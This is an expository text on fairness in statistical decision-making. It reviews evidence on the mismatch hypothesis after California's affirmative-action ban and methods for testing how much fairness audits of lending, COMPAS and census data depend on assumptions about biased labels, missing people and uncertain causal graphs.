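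The ban also shows how admission affects students. According to the *mismatch hypothesis*, preferences harm some of the people they favour by placing them in courses for which they are not prepared. Admission can then lower a student's prospects, much as a loan she cannot repay lowers her credit score. Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, followed everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002. After the ban, Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants went to less selective colleges, and fewer of them completed degrees, especially among those with weaker school records. Their average wages as young adults fell by about 5 percent, mainly because Hispanic applicants earned less. The ban also discouraged thousands of qualified students from applying, which is the kind of sampling loop that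 Palit and colleagues simulate.

Other researchers have found some evidence of mismatch in the same university system. In *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields* (2016), Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz estimate that less-prepared minority students at the top campuses would have been more likely to complete science degrees at less selective ones. In *Affirmative Action and University Fit* (2014), Arcidiacono and colleagues report that minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by about 4 percentage points after the ban. They attribute only about a fifth of the rise to a better match between students and campuses, and most of the rest to changes in who enrolled and to more support from the universities.

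These results conflict less than they appear to, because the graduation rate covers only people who enrolled, and the ban changed who enrolled. If students with weaker records no longer get in, the rate rises even if nobody is better off. Bleemer avoids this selection bias by counting all applicants, including those who went elsewhere, so the study is better evidence of the ban's overall effect. The estimate for science degrees is harder to reconcile, since Bleemer found that fewer applicants completed these degrees after the ban and that their persistence in science courses did not improve. Mismatch may still affect some students in demanding subjects, but in California it was not large enough for the ban to benefit the applicants it was supposed to protect.

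## How far conclusions move when the assumptions change

Bleemer could test the mismatch hypothesis because the data covered every applicant, including those who enrolled elsewhere. Lenders and courts rarely have such data, so they must judge fairness without checking some of their assumptions. They can still calculate how much the judgment depends on each assumption, which statisticians call *sensitivity analysis*.

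### Best and worst cases

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which an auditor first draws the suspected bias as a causal graph, for example with an arrow from group A to the recorded label Y. She then sets a limit, δ, on the size of the bias, such as P(Y ≠ Y*) ≤ δ for wrong labels, where Y* is the true label, or P(S = 0) ≤ δ for missing people. A computer searches the causal models that fit the graph, the limit and the records, and reports the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure among them. Finding a range instead of a single value is called *partial identification*. Repeating the search with larger limits shows when the range becomes too wide to be useful.

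The search is manageable when each variable can take only a few values. For instance, a yes-or-no decision that depends on group membership can follow only four patterns: always approve, always refuse, approve only group 0, or approve only group 1. A causal model then lists the share of people each pattern applies to, and the computer searches over those shares.

The lender's approval rule shows how much a few errors can matter. According to the records, it approves 90 percent of the people who repaid in group 0 and 60 percent of those in group 1, a gap of 30 points. Suppose up to 10 of the 200 labels are wrong.

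| What the lender assumes about the wrong labels | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any label may be wrong | 18 points | 42 points |
| Clerks only ever marked repayments as defaults | 20 points | 39 points |
| They did this only in group 1 | 28 points | 39 points |
| They also did it equally often to people the rule approves and people it refuses | 30 points | 30 points |

The gap is smallest if 10 people in group 1 whom the rule refuses are recorded as having repaid but in fact defaulted. The true-positive rate in group 1 is then 36 out of 50, or 72 percent. With 20 such errors, the gap would disappear. In the last row, the gap cannot change because the errors leave the proportions intact. If clerks had misrecorded five repayments as defaults, the rule would approve three of those people and refuse two, so the rate would be 39 out of 65, still 60 percent.

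The records are the same in all four rows. Only the assumptions narrow the range.

### Benchmark datasets

Fawkes and colleagues looked for three kinds of bias in datasets commonly used to test fairness methods: label bias, selection bias, and bias from a firm's other policies, such as an interest rate that makes default more likely. They report that of 14 datasets connected with a real decision, 69 percent have label bias, 85 percent have selection bias and 85 percent have outcomes shaped by other policies. Every dataset has at least one of these problems, and about 60 percent have all three.

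The exact percentages are doubtful because the paper's appendix lists only 12 such datasets, 9 with label bias and 11 with each of the other two biases. The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgment of how each dataset came about, and they do not measure the size of any bias. But the general finding is hard to dispute, since most of the datasets concern crime, credit or admissions, where the label is imperfect or exists only for people who were accepted.

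Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records. They then allowed for up to 5 percent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. At those limits, the largest possible gap in error rates reached the measure's maximum, so the audit could no longer rule out any degree of unfairness.

This is partly because a small share of a dataset can be a large share of one group. Women make up about a third of the Adult dataset, and only about one in nine of them earns more than $50,000. High-earning women are therefore less than 4 percent of the dataset, so errors in 5 percent of the labels could, at worst, affect all of them.

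This is a worst case, since clerks and census-takers do not make errors in the pattern that would distort an audit most. But an auditor who wants to rule it out must state and defend assumptions about the errors.

### Why demographic parity is the most robust criterion

Fawkes and colleagues repeated the analysis across the benchmark datasets. They trained 18 models on each, using three model types and six fairness criteria, and recorded how quickly the largest possible gap grew with the size of the bias. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion. Equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates were less robust, and equalized odds was less robust still, because it takes the larger of those two gaps. Equal precision and its counterpart for negative predictions were the least robust on average, although the order varied between datasets.

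The lender's approval rates of 80 and 40 percent do not depend on the labels, so wrong labels cannot change them. Ten missing applicants could move the 40-point gap only to between 33 and 44 points. Precision can change much more. The rule approves just 40 people in group 1, of whom 36 repaid according to the records. Ten wrong labels among them could lower precision from 90 to 65 percent.

Demographic parity is robust because it ignores the outcome, but critics usually object to it for the same reason. A lender cannot tell from approval rates, however accurately measured, whether reliable applicants in both groups get loans. If true repayment rates differ between the groups, even a perfectly accurate model fails the criterion, and measuring that failure precisely does not make it evidence of unfairness. An auditor should therefore choose the criterion first and then ask how well the data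 can support it.

### COMPAS under opposite assumptions

The COMPAS data use arrests as a proxy for offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found that even small biases in this proxy could call an audit's conclusions into question. They assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending had done so, and that the only errors were offenders the police never caught. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced their limits for a model trained on the COMPAS data, then assumed the reverse, that the police caught every offender but also recorded some innocent people as reoffending.

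Which error rate an auditor can trust depends on the direction of the errors in the records. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the recorded false-negative rate is correct if the only errors are uncaught offenders, however many there are, and that the recorded false-positive rate is correct if the only errors are wrongful records. Both results also require that, among people in the same group with the same true outcome, the chance of a recording error does not depend on the model's prediction.

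ProPublica found that the COMPAS score had a false-positive rate of 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, a gap of 22 points. Undetected reoffending would change that gap. Out of every 100 white defendants, about 61 had no new arrest, and 14 of those had received a higher-risk score. If 10 of the 61 had in fact reoffended without being caught, and were scored like the white reoffenders who were caught, about 5 of them would have had higher-risk scores. That would leave 9 false positives among 51 defendants, or 18 percent. The true gap would then be about 27 points if no black reoffenders went undetected. If instead 10 in every 100 black defendants reoffended undetected and no white defendants did, the gap would be about 15 points. In both cases, the false-negative rates would stay at 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

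That last result offers limited reassurance, because the further condition it depends on may not hold. Risk scores draw on past arrests, and people in heavily policed areas are more likely both to have past arrests and to be caught again. Offenders who escape arrest would then tend to have low scores, which breaks the condition and makes the recorded false-negative rate too low. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, so that everyone can see which assumption produces the result.

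### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

All these calculations take the causal graph as given. *Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer it from data, mainly by checking which variables become unrelated when others are held fixed. These checks cannot always determine the direction of every arrow. The group A and the features X are unrelated among people with the same W in all three of the graphs A → W → X, A ← W → X and A ← W ← X, so this pattern alone cannot distinguish them. A collider, A → W ← X, produces a different pattern and can be identified.

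Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use causal discovery to test how much an audit depends on the causal graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to check by hand. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph it allows. For each graph, they fit equations and use these to work out what each person's features would have been in the other group. The audit then counts how many decisions change, and the spread of that count across graphs gives an interval.

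The method also lets the auditor impose restrictions, such as forbidding an arrow. In one experiment, the researchers simulated data for 1,000 people with a group attribute, A, and two features, X₁ and X₂. They audited a logistic regression that used only the features. The table shows what share of its negative decisions would have been positive if people in group 0 had belonged to group 1.

| Restriction on the graph | Average share of decisions that change | 95 percent interval |
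| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.21 | 0 to 0.60 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.07 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.18 | 0 to 0.59 |

The same classifier therefore looks badly unfair or almost perfectly fair, depending on one restriction. The researchers assigned group membership at random when they made the data, so the row where A comes first is right and the figure near zero is wrong. Yet the wrong figure has the narrowest interval in the table. The interval measures only how much the estimates vary across the graphs that satisfy a restriction, not whether the restriction is true.

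Valério and colleagues also audited three classifiers trained on the COMPAS data without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before criminal history and the current charge. With this ordering, changing white defendants to black turned 27 to 42 percent of the "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. The intervals were narrow.

Rho and colleagues reached a very different result with records from the same county. Their discovery algorithm allows for hidden common causes, and in their final graph, race is connected to the COMPAS score only through such causes. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by construction, and the score counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. The whole disparity appears as a spurious effect of 23 to 28 percentage points. Rho and colleagues tested the original score, while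 the other audit tested new classifiers. But the difference in graphs would have been enough to separate the results, because the other audit's graph excludes the hidden causes to which Rho and colleagues attribute the entire racial gap.

In the Adult data, Valério and colleagues found no clear sign of discrimination when they left the graph unrestricted, and the uncertainty was large. When they required age, race, sex and native country to come first in the graph, they found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women, even though uncertainty about the graph as a whole increased. An auditor can therefore be confident in the verdict despite doubts about many arrows, if those arrows hardly affect the decision.

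### Three algorithms and a record of their disagreement

Conclusions also depend on the choice of causal discovery algorithm. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms on the Adult data and looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income. The PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are unrelated given others, found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through marital status, type of employer and working hours. GES, which searches for the graph that best fits the data, also found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, could fully determine the direction of only one path, from marital status to income.

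These outputs conflict less than they seem to. PC and GES assume that nothing important is missing from the data. FCI does not, so it leaves more questions open, and its lack of a conclusion about sex does not contradict the other two. Reports of such results can mislead if they turn "GES found no path from race to income" in one set of columns into "race does not affect income" in American society, because the data contain no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or access to good schools.

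Zanna and colleagues worry that a finding loses its qualifications as it passes from analysts to managers and regulators. Their principle of *causal humility* requires disclosing the assumptions that matter, keeping the finding open to challenge, accepting "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and giving a claim only as much authority as its evidence supports. To apply it, they propose a *Causal Card*, a short document that accompanies a fairness claim. The table condenses the card they filled in for Adult.

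| Part of the card | Entry for the Adult example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision and claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has a causal path to income above the threshold |
| Causal models considered | The graphs from PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully oriented paths count; the data omit discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education |
| Stability | The paths from sex and race depend on the algorithm |
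| Status of the claim | Sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved |
| Response | Make no categorical claim about discrimination from any single graph |

Each claim has its own status, because the same graph may support some claims well and others badly. An institution may still have reason to act when a claim is "unresolved". Zanna and colleagues think uncertainty can be a reason for extra precaution if a system might be causing serious harm.

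The proposal's obvious weakness, which it acknowledges, is that there is no general rule for deciding which alternative models belong on the card. An analyst who wants a "stable" result can leave out models that would change it, and a company that wants to delay a remedy can include implausible ones. Critics could at least see from the card which models the analyst chose. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers understand the cards or act differently because of them.

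### Rules that tolerate a wrong model

An institution that cannot wait for agreement on one causal model can look for a rule that is acceptable under several. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) train one predictor to be counterfactually fair under several causal models at once. They point out that exact fairness under all of them may be possible only for a rule that treats everyone identically.

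A version of the lender's three-point example shows why. Suppose scores are whole numbers, and one expert believes that belonging to group 1 lowers a score by 3 points, while another believes the effect is 2 points. An applicant from group 1 scores 7. Under the first expert's model, the lender must treat her like someone in group 0 who scores 10, and under the second, like someone in group 0 who scores 9. To satisfy both models, the lender must therefore give group 0 applicants with 9 and 10 the same decision. The same argument for a group 1 applicant who scores 6 links 8 with 9, and so on along the scale, until the lender must approve everybody or nobody.

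Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference, ε, between the predictions for a person and for her counterfactual, and penalise only larger differences during training. Suppose the lender's predicted chance of repayment rises by 5 percentage points for each point of score. If the lender adds 2.5 points to every score in group 1, the prediction is off by 2.5 percentage points under either expert's model. In tests on the law school and COMPAS data, with two causal models for each, the predictors became more accurate as the allowed difference grew. A small difference in a prediction can still change a decision near the cut-off, as it did for many of Álvarez's loan applicants.

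Testing a predictor against a list of models guards only against the mistakes someone thought to include. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, instead consider any hidden common cause up to a chosen strength. In the law school data, for instance, motivation might raise both a student's earlier grades and her entrance test score. They express the strength of such a cause as a correlation between the noise terms of the two variables. They build a predictor that would be fair if the correlation were zero. Then they assume some other correlation, recalculate each student's counterfactual and measure how far the prediction moves.

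Even a weak hidden cause made the predictor less fair, and its fairness then declined only gradually until the correlation was close to 1. A second test, which predicted the health of British hospital staff from a 2014 survey, showed a similar pattern. Kilbertus and colleagues report that ordinary predictors were less fair in both tests, at every strength they tried. However, they measured the ordinary predictors differently, by their distance from the predictions of the supposedly fair one. This weakens the comparison, because a predictor could be far from those predictions without being equally far from fair.

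Someone also has to judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be. An analyst works out how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then asks experts whether anything that strong could exist. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this reasoning to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

Partial identification can avoid that step, but it gives a range of answers instead of one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies it to outcome data that exist only for selected people, and derives the range of trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity consistent with the data. If outcomes are missing at random, so that selected and unselected people with the same recorded attributes have the same outcomes on average, the range shrinks to a single answer.

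The example of the loan officer who noticed something that was never recorded in the file shows the risk of assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Of 100 applicants with identical files, the officer approved 50, and 45 of them repaid. Without any assumption about the other 50, the repayment rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent. Assuming that outcomes are missing at random gives a single estimate of 90 percent. The true rate in the example was 70 percent, which is within the range but 20 percentage points below the estimate.

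Extra data can narrow a range without such an assumption. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets that share some variables when no single dataset has everything an audit needs. In its tests, the true value of the fairness measure always fell within the resulting limits, though the tests covered only one measure and few variables.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) handles uncertain arrows in the causal graph by grouping variables into clusters and inferring arrows only between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. It then trains the model to reduce the worst unfairness across the possible adjustments for common causes. The table compares four of these approaches by what they leave to human judgment.

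| Approach | What may be uncertain | What someone must still supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell and colleagues | Which of several models is true | The list of models and the allowed difference |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | The strength of hidden common causes | The rest of the graph and a plausible limit |
| Chikahara | Arrows between clusters of variables | The clusters, the acceptable features, and a reason to exclude hidden common causes |
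| Rho and colleagues | The equations and the hidden causes | Enough background knowledge to choose among the graphs that fit |

The approach of Rho and colleagues assumes the least about equations, so its answers are often imprecise. The spurious effect of age on the COMPAS score could be anywhere from −26 to +32 percentage points, so the data did not show even whether it was positive or negative.

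### What better evidence can settle

Chikahara's example of an acceptable feature is the result of a strength test, which an employer may use when hiring for a physically demanding job even though men's and women's results differ. A person, not an algorithm, decides that the test is acceptable. A critic could object on factual grounds that the job needs less strength than the employer claims, or on moral grounds that the employer should redesign the job.

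Russell and colleagues' method handles disagreement about which causal paths are acceptable by adding another model to the list. This is practical, but it compromises between moral views as though they were competing estimates of the same quantity. Zanna and colleagues separate moral disagreements from factual ones. Better data, experiments or expert knowledge may show which way an arrow points or how strong a hidden cause is, but they cannot show whether a lender may hold the effects of a bad school against someone. Some disputes are both factual and moral, as when one analyst regards years of education as a qualification and another as a record of past disadvantage.

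The applicant from group 1 scored 7, and the lender required 9. Her group's average score is 3 points lower, of which b points come from unequal conditions and the rest from measurement error. Suppose the evidence shows only that b is between 0.5 and 2.5. Someone who objects only to measurement error would correct her score to between 7.5 and 9.5, and couldn't tell whether the lender should approve her. If better data narrowed the range for b to between 1.5 and 2.5, her corrected score would be at most 8.5, and this person would refuse her. Someone who also objects to unequal conditions would add 3 points whatever b is, and approve her in either case. The two people might have agreed to approve her before the new data arrived, but they would certainly disagree afterwards.
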